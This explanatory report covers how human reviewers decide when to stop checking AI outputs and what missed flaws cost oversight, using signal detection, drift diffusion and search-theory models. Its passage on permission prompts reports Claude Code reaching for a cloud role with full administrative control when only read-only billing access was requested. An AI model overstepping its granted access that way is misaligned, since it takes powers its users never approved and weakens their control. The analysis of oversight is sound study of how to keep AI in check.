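# When human reviewers stop checking AI outputs and what that costs oversight

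## What reviewers do with AI outputs and what a missed flaw costs

Human review of AI output means having a person examine what an AI system produces before anyone relies on it. Software teams review code that AI wrote, firms review reports that AI drafted, and users of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software) approve or refuse the agents' actions one by one. AI developers also pay people to rate answers, and train their models on the ratings. Reviewers rarely check everything, and when they stop, any flaws they haven't found are approved along with the rest of the output. Psychologists' models of how people gather evidence until they have enough for a verdict are relevant to when reviewers stop, as are mathematical models of when a search is no longer worth continuing.

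In this report, a flaw is anything in an output that its owner would send back if they knew of it. An escape is a flaw that is still in an output after it passes review. Review depth is how much a reviewer checks an output before stopping, measured in minutes or number of checks.

Plans for keeping AI under human control depend heavily on review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention, and a person with the power to stop a system must first notice the problem. The EU's AI Act rests on the same assumption. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers of high-risk AI systems must enable the people who oversee them to spot anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the output, and override or halt the system. The duty does not apply yet. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, sets the start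 at 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 14 sets no minimum depth of review. In the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter said, "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

### Four kinds of review

The quickest kind of review is approving an agent's action. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can pause before it runs a command and ask the user for permission. The user reads a line or two, usually in the middle of other work, and answers yes or no. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work. In one incident inside the company, someone asked for read-only access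 to billing data, and Claude tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check caught it, but a person reviewing the prompt would have had to know what the role's name meant. Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing the prompts with that automated check, and its argument was supported by an experiment in which testers let most planted dangerous commands through.

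In code review, the reviewer has more to read and can be misled in more ways. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a typical case in which an agent has finished a change, the tests pass, and a reviewer is looking at a compact diff, the list of lines added and removed. The passing tests and compact diff make approval seem reasonable, but the tests may never have exercised the behaviour that matters, and the diff may not show the riskiest decisions. To find out, the reviewer has to work out what the code does outside the diff, which can take far longer than reading the diff itself.

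Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who ask the same AI model for the same one-page brief, with figures from three companies' filings. Writing the brief by hand takes ninety minutes. One analyst checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures, and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it, and finishes in six minutes.

Rating answers for training differs from these cases because nobody is waiting to use the output. Suppose a rater compares two answers to a question about drug interactions, a fluent one that cites a study and a shorter, more hesitant one. Looking up the study would take four minutes, and the rater has sixty more pairs to get through. If the rater prefers the fluent answer without checking and the study does not exist, that answer goes into the training data as an example of a good answer, and the developer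 trains the model to produce more like it.

### Two decisions

In all four cases the reviewer decides what verdict to give and when to stop looking. These decisions are easy to confuse because the second usually settles the first. A reviewer who finds a flaw has a reason to reject. A reviewer who has found nothing after five minutes knows much less, because the report could be sound or could have a wrong figure on page six. Reviewers therefore tend to approve a report because they have decided to stop looking.

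The analyst who finished in six minutes may have judged everything they looked at well. Better judgment would not have helped, because the wrong figures only show up when compared with the filings, which the analyst never opened. With a permission prompt, a single keystroke covers both the decision whether to check and the decision whether to approve, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the reviewer considered the request or approved it by reflex.

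### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people detect faint signals in noise, provides the standard terms for reviewers' verdicts. Flagging a flawed output is a hit, approving a flawed output is a miss, and flagging a sound output is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of flawed outputs that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for sound outputs. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) use the theory in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* to score how well job candidates check an AI's work.

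From the two rates come two measures. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the reviewer tells flawed outputs from sound ones. Bias, written c, is how much evidence the reviewer wants before raising a flag. If z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag outputs. The literature, including *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025), calls this a conservative bias. The term can mislead because a "conservative" reviewer in this sense lets outputs through.

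The counts below are made up. Three reviewers each get the same 200 outputs, of which 40 contain a flaw.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 40 flawed) | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Misses | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| False alarms (of 160 sound) | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| Correct approvals | 144 | 156 | 152 |
| Hit rate | 75% | 50% | 37.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.33 |
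| Bias (c) | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Correct verdicts | 87% | 88% | 83.5% |

Ben gives slightly more correct verdicts than Ana but misses twice as many flaws. They are equally good at telling flawed outputs from sound ones, but Ben needs more evidence before he objects. Anyone who compared them on accuracy would prefer Ben, though he could be the worse choice if a missed flaw does more harm than a false alarm. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticizes evaluations of AI decision aids for reporting accuracy and how often people agree with the AI, because these measures don't show whether the tool's design has shifted the user's evidence threshold.

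Cleo judges as well as Ana does, but she opens only half of the outputs and approves the rest unread, so she gets half as many hits and half as many false alarms. The formulas give her a lower sensitivity and a stronger reluctance to flag, though neither describes what she does. A manager who relied on these scores might send her for training in spotting errors, when her problem is that she leaves half of the outputs unread. Signal detection theory uses only verdicts, which don't show where a reviewer stopped looking. Finding that out requires a record of the time she spent or the checks she made.

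An approval rate is even less informative. Users who approve 97% of prompts could be checking perfectly, if 3% of the commands are bad and those are the ones they refuse, or they could be refusing at random. The contrast with the 39% rejection rate for plans is suggestive, as Anthropic points out, but people also reject plans because they want something else done, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone.

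### What stopping early costs

Stopping a review early saves time, but the harm from missed flaws usually appears later and somewhere else. Lijo proposes a way to measure each. Time saved is the difference in average working time per task between two ways of working. Lijo states it as a share of the time the work takes without AI, but minutes are easier to follow here. Extra escapes is the difference in the share of finished outputs that still contain a flaw, as judged by an auditor who checks work from both ways of working without knowing which is which. Lijo defines these measures for comparing work with and without AI, but they serve equally well for comparing a short review with a long one.

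Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the break-even defect cost:

break-even defect cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra escapes per task

Suppose a quicker process saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more flawed outputs in every hundred. It then saves 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours, for each additional flawed output. The quicker process is worthwhile only if dealing with each of those flaws after release takes less than ten hours. Health economists use the same ratio to decide whether a treatment is worth its price. The ratio can be calculated without first agreeing on how serious a flaw is. A wrong figure in a board memo may matter far more than a wrong colour on a slide, and the owner of the work is the person likely to know how much.

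The ratio is needed only when choosing between processes means trading speed against missed flaws. A process that is faster and lets through no more flaws is better. A slower process that lets through fewer flaws is worth the extra time when a missed flaw costs more than the break-even figure.

### The consultants

The best-known data for such a calculation come from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), a randomised experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The journal article is from March 2026, but the experiment took place in 2023 and used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April that year. Because that model is now very old, the results are weak evidence of how often current models go wrong, but they are useful for showing how much is lost when a reviewer misses a flaw.

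About half of the consultants (373) worked on a task that the researchers had picked because GPT-4 handled it badly. The consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but it lacked details from the interviews that changed the answer. Given the instructions and all the material, GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion.

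Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them recommended the right brand. Those with GPT-4 and a short training in how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% were right. So the assisted group saved 11.5 minutes per task and produced 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, and Lijo works out the price:

11.5 ÷ 0.245 ≈ 47 minutes per wrong answer

The group with GPT-4 and no training took 30.9 minutes and was right 70.6% of the time. Using the AI on this task saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong recommendation in less than about one and a quarter times as long as the whole job took by hand. That seems unlikely for advice to a chief executive. The break-even time is a rough estimate, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues report a standard error of 5.4 percentage points on the difference in correctness. With the time saving held fixed, it could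 be anywhere from about 33 to 83 minutes.

Graders who did not know the right answer also scored the recommendations for clarity and coherence. The consultants with AI scored higher, including those whose answer was wrong. A partner reviewing the AI-assisted recommendations would have had more wrong ones to catch, and those would have been better written.

The study timed the whole task and did not time checking separately, so the data fit the explanation that the consultants trusted GPT-4 and stopped checking, but do not establish it. Lijo notes that the consultants may instead have known the risk well enough and judged that an experimental task did not deserve more of their time.

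### When stopping is right

Checking less can be sensible. Every check takes time, and when the AI errs rarely enough, or its errors are easy enough to undo, that time is worth more than catching the errors. In one of Lijo's tests, an AI reviewer went through every line of 20 briefs drafted by a smaller model and found nothing to correct. Drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the briefs alone, and took 3.2 times as long. The smaller model had made no errors in 140 briefs.

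Anyone who runs a review process has to judge when the harm from missed flaws outweighs the time saved by stopping early. The reviewer who stops is often badly placed to judge this, because they save their own time immediately, while the harm falls on a client, a colleague or whoever has to restore the database. That harm may not appear for months, and nobody may ever trace it back to the shortened review.

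## Deciding whether an output is sound by gathering evidence up to a threshold

Signal detection theory leaves out time, so it can't explain why one reviewer approves an output after a glance and another approves the same output after twenty minutes. Evidence accumulation models account for time. In these models, a person takes in one piece of noisy evidence after another, keeps a running total, and answers when the total is large enough. A reviewer's decision threshold is the amount of evidence they require before giving a verdict.

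### Wald's test

The idea comes from statistics. In 1945 Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test, a rule for choosing between two hypotheses when observations arrive one at a time. Cognitive scientists later applied it to human choices, as Krajbich (2026), in *The Drift Diffusion Model*, recounts. For a reviewer the two hypotheses are that the output contains a flaw and that it is sound, and the test goes as follows:

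1. Make a check and note the result.
2. Divide the probability of that result on a flawed output by its probability on a sound one. This is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 points towards a flaw, and a ratio below 1 points towards soundness.
3. Take the logarithm of the ratio and add it to the running total.
4. Reject the output if the total has reached an upper threshold, approve it if the total has reached a lower one, and otherwise make another check.

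The thresholds depend on how many mistakes the reviewer will accept. Let α be the acceptable false-alarm rate and β the acceptable miss rate. Wald's approximate thresholds are then

upper threshold = ln[(1 − β) / α]

lower threshold = ln[β / (1 − α)]

A reviewer who wants fewer misses chooses a smaller β. That moves the lower threshold further from zero, so approval takes more clean evidence.

Wald's test needs the fewest checks on average, for both flawed and sound outputs, of any procedure with error rates at least as low. A fixed twenty-item checklist wastes effort on an output that is plainly bad by the third item. The guarantee holds only if the checks are independent and the reviewer knows how often each result occurs on flawed and on sound outputs. Someone must also set the acceptable error rates before the test begins, including how many flawed outputs may pass.

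### Ten clean checks, three, or none

Wald's total starts at zero, but most reviewers begin with a believed error rate, which is the share of outputs they assume contain a flaw. This may differ from the true share. Krajbich notes that Bayesian updating is the same process with the total started at the person's prior belief. To update this way, the reviewer turns the believed error rate into odds (10% becomes 1 to 9) and, after each check, multiplies the odds by that check's likelihood ratio.

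Suppose each check compares one figure in a brief with the filing it came from. If the brief is sound, the check comes back clean 95% of the time, since rounding or a restated account occasionally makes a correct figure look wrong. If the brief is flawed, the check still comes back clean 80% of the time, because most of the figures are right. The likelihood ratio, flawed to sound, is therefore 0.80 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.84 for a clean result and 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4 for a suspicious one.

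A reviewer who initially puts the chance of a flaw at 10%, and approves once it falls below 2%, has to bring the odds down from 0.111 to 0.0204. Each clean check multiplies the odds by 0.84. After nine clean checks the chance of a flaw is still 2.3%, and after ten it is just under 2%. A lower initial estimate can make the review much shorter.

| Believed error rate | Clean checks needed to get below 2% | Chance that a flawed output comes through those checks clean |
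|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 11% |
| 3% | 3 | 51% |
| 1% | 0 | 100% |

All three reviewers apply the same standard, including the one who approves without looking and the one who makes ten checks. They differ only in the error rate they assumed before opening the file. If the true rate is 10%, the reviewer who assumed 3% approves after three clean checks, when the chance of a remaining flaw is still 6.2%, about three times what they meant to allow. Over-trust (believing that the AI errs less often than it does) can therefore defeat a strict standard.

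A suspicious result counts for much more than a clean one. One suspicious result raises the chance that the brief is flawed from 10% to 31%, and a second raises it to 64%. From 31%, the reviewer needs 18 clean checks in a row to get below 2%. A reviewer who relaxes after one odd figure and two clean ones still faces a 24% chance that the brief is flawed.

Improving the check reduces the number of checks needed far more than slightly loosening the standard would. If the check came back clean on only 40% of flawed briefs, with everything else unchanged, a reviewer would need two clean results instead of ten. With the original check, the reviewer would still need five after loosening the approval level from 2% to 5%.

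### The drift diffusion model

People rarely receive evidence in labelled parcels with known likelihood ratios. They read, and their opinion wanders. The drift diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff developed in 1978 into the form that researchers now use, replaces Wald's separate checks with a continuous stream. The running total x changes over each short interval dt by

dx = v dt + s dW

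where v is the drift rate, s is the amount of noise, and dW is a random step that is as likely to go up as down. The person answers when x reaches one of two boundaries, a distance a apart. In the brief-checking example, the total moves by an average of −0.094 per check when the brief is sound and +0.140 when it is flawed. Those averages correspond to the drift rate, and the scatter of individual results around them corresponds to the noise.

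If the total starts midway between the boundaries, the model gives simple formulas for how often the person is right and how long they take on average:

share correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−av/s²))

mean decision time = (a / 2v) × tanh(av / 2s²)

When s and v are both 1 and the boundaries are 2 apart, the reviewer is right 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units of time. With boundaries 4 apart, they are right 98% of the time and take 1.93 units. If the boundaries stay 2 apart but the drift rate halves, as it might when the material is harder to judge, accuracy falls to 73% while the decision takes only about a fifth longer. A manager tracking review times might mistake that small increase for sufficient care. To get back to 88%, the reviewer would have to double the distance between the boundaries and spend four times as long as on the easier material.

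The drift rate is the average speed at which evidence moves a reviewer towards a verdict. It depends on both the output and the reviewer. *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild* (Boag, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reviewed work on air traffic control, driving and maritime surveillance, and found that drift rates fell when people had to divide their attention between tasks. A code reviewer who can run the program and watch it fail has a higher drift rate than one who sees only the diff and is also following a meeting. The second reviewer may not be able to make up for what the diff leaves out by trying harder.

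The decision threshold is how much evidence a reviewer must accumulate before deciding, so a more cautious reviewer has a higher threshold. The standard model assumes that people set it before they see the item and keep it constant, though in some versions it falls as time runs out. Reviewers can raise it deliberately, so it is the parameter that an instruction to "be careful" is most likely to change.

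The starting point represents what the reviewer expected beforehand. If it is close to the "approve" boundary, the reviewer approves outputs quickly and often, including unsound ones, and rejects them slowly. Ben, the reviewer in the previous section's example who was slow to object, may have started near the "approve" boundary or set a distant threshold for rejecting. In some accumulation models, these two descriptions are mathematically equivalent.

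Non-decision time is the time a reviewer spends on anything other than weighing evidence, such as finding the right page, taking in the text and pressing the button. It matters to anyone who estimates review depth from a log, because four minutes with a file open may include one minute of waiting for it to load. Boag and colleagues also point out that a very short non-decision time can be a bad sign, because a controller under extreme time pressure may take in too little of the display to judge it at all.

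Separating these quantities helps because different problems need different fixes. Boag and colleagues link poor information on the display to redesigning it, poor strategy to training, and overload to changing the workload. A reviewer who approves bad outputs quickly probably has a low threshold or a starting point near approval. One who takes a long time and still gets them wrong probably has a low drift rate, and urging that person to slow down will improve accuracy only a little for the extra time.

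### What happens when people take advice from a machine

Psychologists estimate the parameters by having people make hundreds of quick decisions and recording each answer and how long it took. They then look for the parameter values that would produce the same mix of answers and times. Several groups have done this with people who receive advice from a machine. Most of the work below uses the linear ballistic accumulator, a close relative of the drift diffusion model. In this model, each possible answer has its own running total, and the first total to reach its threshold decides the answer.

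Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues analysed a simulated air traffic control task in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (2021). Twenty-four students and members of the public each made 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would pass too close to each other, with eight seconds for each decision. An automated aid recommended an answer for half of the decisions and was right 90% of the time, about as often as the participants were on their own.

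People were right 89% of the time without an aid. Correct advice raised this to 94%, and wrong advice lowered it to 73%. Since the aid was right 90% of the time, the combined accuracy works out at about 92%, a modest gain over either the person or the aid alone. People who gained most from correct advice also tended to lose most from wrong advice (a correlation of 0.79). People took 2.48 seconds on average to overrule wrong advice, compared with 2.02 seconds for matching decisions without an aid.

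Strickland and colleagues examined how the advice affected the decision. It could add evidence for the recommended answer, and with enough added evidence a person might reach the threshold before looking at the aircraft. Or it could slow the build-up of evidence for the opposite answer, in which case the person would still need evidence from the screen. They found both effects, but the slowing was much larger, and thresholds barely changed. Participants kept looking, but evidence that the aid was wrong accumulated more slowly than it would have without the advice.

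If the same thing happens in review, a person can read an AI's report attentively, require as much evidence as before, and still be slow to notice that it is wrong. But the experiment gave people unusually good reasons to stay alert. Agreeing with wrong advice cost nine times as much in the bonus formula as rejecting correct advice, and the instructions warned them that it would cost substantially more. Few workplace reviewers are penalized so promptly for missing an error.

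People also use an aid differently when it is more reliable. In *Automated decision aids* (2023), a follow-up with the same kind of task, participants mostly used a 75% reliable aid as an adviser. With a 95% reliable aid, they accumulated evidence directly from the advice, and those who trusted the aid more did so to a greater extent. According to *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026), people begin to count the advice itself as evidence once the aid is more reliable than they are. This is often sensible, but it means that reviewers are most likely to approve outputs without inspecting them when the AI system outperforms them, even though they were supposed to catch its remaining errors.

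Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, reached a compatible result by another method. They had 36 students sort shapes with an aid that was right 82% or 50% of the time, and found that correct advice generally did not change the students' processing efficiency. Before the analysis, they removed four students who had scored below 50% on difficult shapes when the more reliable aid was wrong, because they judged that these students had not engaged with the task. That exclusion is defensible in a laboratory study of how people process advice, but it removes the people who most resemble a reviewer who has stopped checking.

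People are also not always less cautious when advice comes from a machine. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people recruited online looked at X-rays and agreed or disagreed with advice about whether a bone was broken. The advice was labeled as coming from AI in one block of images and from humans in the other. The human advice supposedly came from other participants in the first experiment and from trained radiologists in the second. Each experiment had 46 participants, and the advice was right on only about 60 to 67% of images.

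Participants took longer to respond to advice labelled as AI than to advice labelled as human, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second. In the fitted models, higher thresholds explained most of the difference. When the advice was right, for example, the estimated threshold for agreeing was 3.90 for AI and 3.51 for human advice in the first experiment, and 4.37 and 4.18 in the second. The drift rates did not differ, so people seemed to extract the same evidence from the image with either adviser, but to need slightly more of it before deciding when the adviser was an AI.

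This effect is small, and the second experiment supports it less firmly. The estimated probability that the AI threshold was higher ranged from 82% to 99% across the four comparisons in the first experiment, and from 31% to 83% in the second. The recruiting notice also described the job as helping to validate an AI, which could have made participants wary of it. Van Maanen and colleagues estimated that participants' general readiness to agree was 5 to 30 times the size of the difference between AI and human advice. In the first experiment, participants agreed with 26% of the wrong advice.

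Another reason for caution is that the best-fitting models allowed the threshold to depend on whether the advice was right, which nobody could know before examining the X-ray. Boag, Innes and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence-Accumulation Modeling*, call it circular to let a threshold depend on what the person is trying to find out. This problem affects the comparison between AI and human labels less, because participants knew the label in advance. The size of the bias towards agreeing is harder to trust, because some of what the model counts as a threshold effect may be evidence from the image.

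A third set of estimates concerns whom people choose to ask. In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) gave 102 Colombian students 30 imaginary situations, some calling for facts and some for personal advice. The students moved a slider towards an AI or a human. The average drift rate was −1.26 in the factual situations and 0.70 in the personal ones, with negative values favouring the AI. The starting point was 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is neutral, and thresholds differed modestly (2.94 for factual and 3.37 for personal situations). So the students' preferences seem to have come mostly from how they judged each situation, with little general leaning towards either source.

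The students never saw an answer, so these numbers are weak evidence about how people check one. A slider is also an awkward fit for a model of one choice between two discrete responses. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas report a strong correlation (0.74) between drift rates and slider positions, but they estimated the drift rates from choices that the slider positions had determined, so much of the correlation follows from the method. The study does give a reason to doubt that a reviewer has a single level of trust in AI. The same person may rely on AI heavily for a date and hardly at all for advice about a colleague.

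### When a review lasts longer than a few seconds

All of these experiments involved short, separate decisions, unlike a long review. According to Boag and colleagues' 2025 guide, the standard models assume that one uninterrupted process leads to one response, that evidence arrives at a constant average rate, and that the threshold stays fixed. Some researchers advise using these models only where decisions average less than 1.5 seconds. Reviewing a long report violates all of these assumptions. The reviewer reads a section, looks up a source, answers a message, comes back less patient, and makes dozens of small judgments before the overall one.

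The models can also work for somewhat slower decisions. In their 2022 review, Boag and colleagues found close fits for tasks with average times of 2 to 10 seconds, and the parameters responded to changes in the task as they do in faster experiments. They also cite simulations in which the standard models gave sensible results for decisions averaging up to 7.4 seconds, even though the simulated process had several stages. These times cover most permission prompts. But the analyst in the previous section who skimmed an AI-written brief took six minutes, 36 times the longest of those averages, and the one who checked it properly took about 200 times that average.

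Length matters less than how the checks depend on one another. Suppose the reviewer who started at 10% and wanted ten clean results runs all ten checks against the same faulty summary instead of the filings. All ten will give the same result. If they are clean, the reviewer will believe the chance of a flaw has fallen to just under 2%, but it will have fallen only to 8.6%, where the first check left it. Real checks usually lie somewhere between full independence and this extreme. Ten tests written by the agent that wrote the code may reflect the agent's misunderstanding of the task, and a reviewer who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will stop too soon.

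The models also can't easily represent a reviewer who gathers no evidence. Fitting them requires data free of guesses and other responses produced by a different process, so researchers screen those responses out. In the previous section's example, Cleo approved half of her outputs without reading them. A researcher fitting a drift diffusion model would want to discard those approvals, even though they are what Cleo's manager would most want to know about.

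The arithmetic of Wald's test carries over best, because it counts checks however long each one takes. A lower believed error rate still leads to fewer checks, a more revealing check can still replace many weak ones, and a suspicious result should still lengthen a review considerably. When checks are dependent, the reviewer has to consider how likely each new result would be given the earlier results, so a check that could only repeat an earlier one adds nothing to the total.

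The fitted parameters carry over less well. They are most believable for permission prompts and quick ratings, where one person makes many similar decisions, each within seconds. Even there, the 2025 guide recommends about 200 decisions per condition, with errors in at least 5% of them, and someone has to know which approvals were errors. Few reviewers complete 200 comparable reviews of long reports under constant conditions. For that kind of work, "low drift rate" and "low threshold" are useful hypotheses about why a reviewer missed something, but a manager can't determine either from a table of review times.

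Each check that finds no error is only weak evidence that a report is sound. A reviewer of a long, mostly sound report may therefore spend an hour checking without finding anything decisive, and has to choose when to stop.

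## Deciding how long to keep looking

Another minute of checking a brief is worthwhile if it is likely enough to turn up a flaw and if catching that flaw would save enough trouble later. Search theory, a branch of mathematics that grew out of naval operations, deals with the same problem of how long to keep looking for something that may not be there.

### The detection curve

Suppose the brief does contain a flaw, and the reviewer looks for it steadily with no idea where it is. Let κ, the mean search time, be the average number of minutes needed to find a flaw that is present. In any short interval dt, a reviewer who hasn't found the flaw yet has a chance dt/κ of finding it. The chance of still having missed it therefore shrinks in proportion to itself and equals e^(−t/κ) after t minutes. The detection curve is the chance of having found the flaw by then:

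s(t) = 1 − e^(−t/κ)

If κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of the flaws in five minutes, 86% in ten, and 95% in fifteen. The third five minutes therefore add only about 9 percentage points.

The mathematician Bernard Koopman set out this theory in a confidential report for the US Navy in 1946 and later published reworked versions, ending with *The Theory of Search* (Koopman, 1957). In *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961), Jacques de Guenin extended the theory to detection curves of any shape, because he thought the exponential curve was fairly realistic for many military searches but fit others poorly.

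### The best checking time

Lijo uses the exponential curve to work out how long someone should check an AI's draft. A share q of drafts contain a flaw. Repairing a flaw that the reviewer finds takes R minutes, and an escape costs somebody c minutes later on. A review of t minutes then costs, on average,

t + q s(t) R + q [1 − s(t)] c

minutes per draft, for checking, repairs and escapes respectively. At time t, one more minute of checking finds a flaw in about q e^(−t/κ)/κ of drafts, and each find saves c − R minutes. Checking is worth continuing as long as

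q e^(−t/κ) (c − R) / κ > 1

and the reviewer should stop when the two sides are equal. Solving for t gives

best checking time = κ ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

The break-even error rate is q†. If the AI errs less often than that, the burden of checking outweighs the harm it prevents by catching errors, and the best checking time is zero.

For example, a flaw in a short note might take an average of 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, but 600 to put right if the reviewer misses it. The break-even error rate is then 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%. If 10% of notes contain a flaw, the best checking time is 5 × ln(11.8), or 12.3 minutes. Sending the notes out unchecked would lead to an average of 60 minutes of later work per note. A 5-minute check reduces the average total time per note, including checking and repairs, to 27.7 minutes, and a 12.3-minute check reduces it to 18.3. A 30-minute check catches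 nearly every flaw, but the total rises to 31.1 minutes.

### Better models, shorter reviews

The formula has a surprising consequence, which appears when the error rate changes and everything else about the note stays the same.

| Error rate (q) | Best checking time | Share of flaws caught | Notes that go out with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% |
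| 5% | 8.9 min | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 min | 0% | 0.5% |

Replacing a model that errs in 10% of notes with one that errs in 2% shortens the review by eight minutes, but the approved notes contain as many flaws as before. The reviewer stops when another minute of checking saves only a minute of later work. That point depends on how many undetected flaws remain, not how many there were at the start, so a reviewer with a worse model works longer to reach the same level. The approved notes have fewer flaws only when the model's error rate falls below q†, where reviewers don't check at all.

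So if a firm adopts a better model and then sees shorter reviews with no fall in escapes, its reviewers may be doing exactly what they should. To distinguish them from reviewers who were already checking too little, the firm would need to know q, κ and c as well as the escape rate.

Checking time also depends on the logarithm of the error rate, q, so each tenfold fall in q removes the same 2.3κ minutes (11.5 minutes for the note), as long as q stays above q†. When a missed error would do so much harm that q† is below 0.1%, raising the share of correct drafts from 99% to 99.9% saves as much checking time as raising it from 90% to 99%.

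Making flaws easier to find does produce cleaner work. Suppose the AI links every figure in the note to its source, and the mean search time falls from 5 minutes to 2.5. The break-even rate halves to 0.42%, and so does the share of notes that go out with a flaw. At an error rate of 10%, the review also gets shorter, from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. At an error rate of 1%, it gets longer, from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because checks that were barely worth making are now well worth the time. Higher stakes also lower the escape rate, but they make the review longer. If an escape were as bad as losing 6,000 minutes instead of 600, and the mean search time were still 5 minutes, the best review at a 10% error rate would take 24 minutes and let through about a tenth as many flaws.

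A firm also has to find out whether its model's error rate is below the break-even rate before it stops checking. Lijo calculates that the firm would have to audit 352 of these notes and find no errors to be 95% confident that their error rate is under 0.85%.

### What the formula assumes

The formula rests on five assumptions, and its results change in different ways when they fail.

1. A draft has at most one flaw that matters. Long outputs often have several, and finding one may change the reviewer's estimate of how many are left. The proofreading models below deal with this case.

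2. The detection curve is exponential. Lijo also tried curves on which finding a flaw gets steadily harder or steadily easier as the search goes on. The best checking time then no longer follows the logarithm of q, and the escape rate drifts as the model improves. One reason for a different curve is that some flaws are harder to see than others.

3. Repaired drafts are sound. Suppose one repair in ten leaves a flaw behind. At an error rate of 10%, the best review is then slightly shorter, at 11.8 minutes, and escapes rise from 0.85% to 1.85%. Half of these come from bad repairs. A better model needs fewer repairs, so in this case it does make the approved work cleaner.

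4. The reviewer knows the error rate and counts the whole cost of an escape. A reviewer who over-trusts the AI will stop too early. So will one who feels only part of the harm. If the reviewer bears a tenth of the 600 minutes, the break-even rate as they experience it is 5 ÷ 50, or 10%. At a true error rate of 10%, this reviewer has no reason to check anything.

5. The reviewer commits to a fixed time and reads the whole draft. A reviewer who instead stops at the first flaw should go on until the chance that this draft is flawed has fallen to q†. That takes 12.8 minutes of finding nothing when q is 10%. This is like the approval threshold in Wald's test, except that costs now determine where it lies. Escapes are then 0.60% at an error rate of 30%, 0.77% at 10% and 0.84% at 2%, so a better model lets slightly more flaws through.

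The formula also ignores false alarms, which add repair time without preventing any escapes.

The exponential curve fails most clearly when a reviewer can check everything. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which examined briefs containing nine figures and could look up each one in the original filing. Its instructions counted a look-up as 3 minutes and an escape as 600. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile above an error rate of 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%. In 120 reviews, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate. At 2% it looked up nothing in three reviews out of four, at 5% it checked every figure in 54% of reviews, and from 10% upwards it always checked everything. It checked some figures but not all in only 4% of the reviews. The average number of look-ups rose with the logarithm of the error rate, roughly as the formula predicts,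 but individual reviews did not follow the formula.

Partial checks had some value in this task. In a separate part of the experiment, the reviewer caught 32% of deliberately planted flaws with one look-up, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Because the reviewer was following prices in its instructions, the test provides little evidence about how people decide how long to keep looking.

When a full check catches everything, a better model can lead to more errors in approved work. If the error rate in Lijo's task is 10%, the reviewer should check all nine figures and will catch every error. If a new model lowers the rate to 4%, the reviewer should stop checking, and 4% of briefs go out with a flaw. The client then sees more mistakes, even though the total loss falls from 27 minutes per brief to 24.

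### Reading a text again and again

In 1982, the statisticians Yang, Wackerly and Rosalsky proposed a version of this problem in which a proofreader has to decide when to stop rereading a manuscript that contains an unknown number of misprints. On every reading, the proofreader catches each remaining misprint with probability p. Each reading costs a fixed amount, and each misprint left at the end costs another fixed amount.

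*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter, uses a rule that looks one step ahead to decide when a proofreader should stop rereading. The proofreader stops when the misprints that the next reading is expected to catch would cost less, if left in, than the reading itself. This rule can end the work too early, since a poor reading might be followed by a very productive one. It is optimal if the expected number of misprints caught can only fall from one reading to the next, whatever the proofreader finds.

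The simplest case is a manuscript whose misprints follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events scattered independently through a long text. If the average number of misprints is λ, then the average number left after n readings is λ(1 − p)^n, and the proofreader should stop at the first n for which

λ p (1 − p)^n ≤ cost of a reading ÷ cost of a missed misprint

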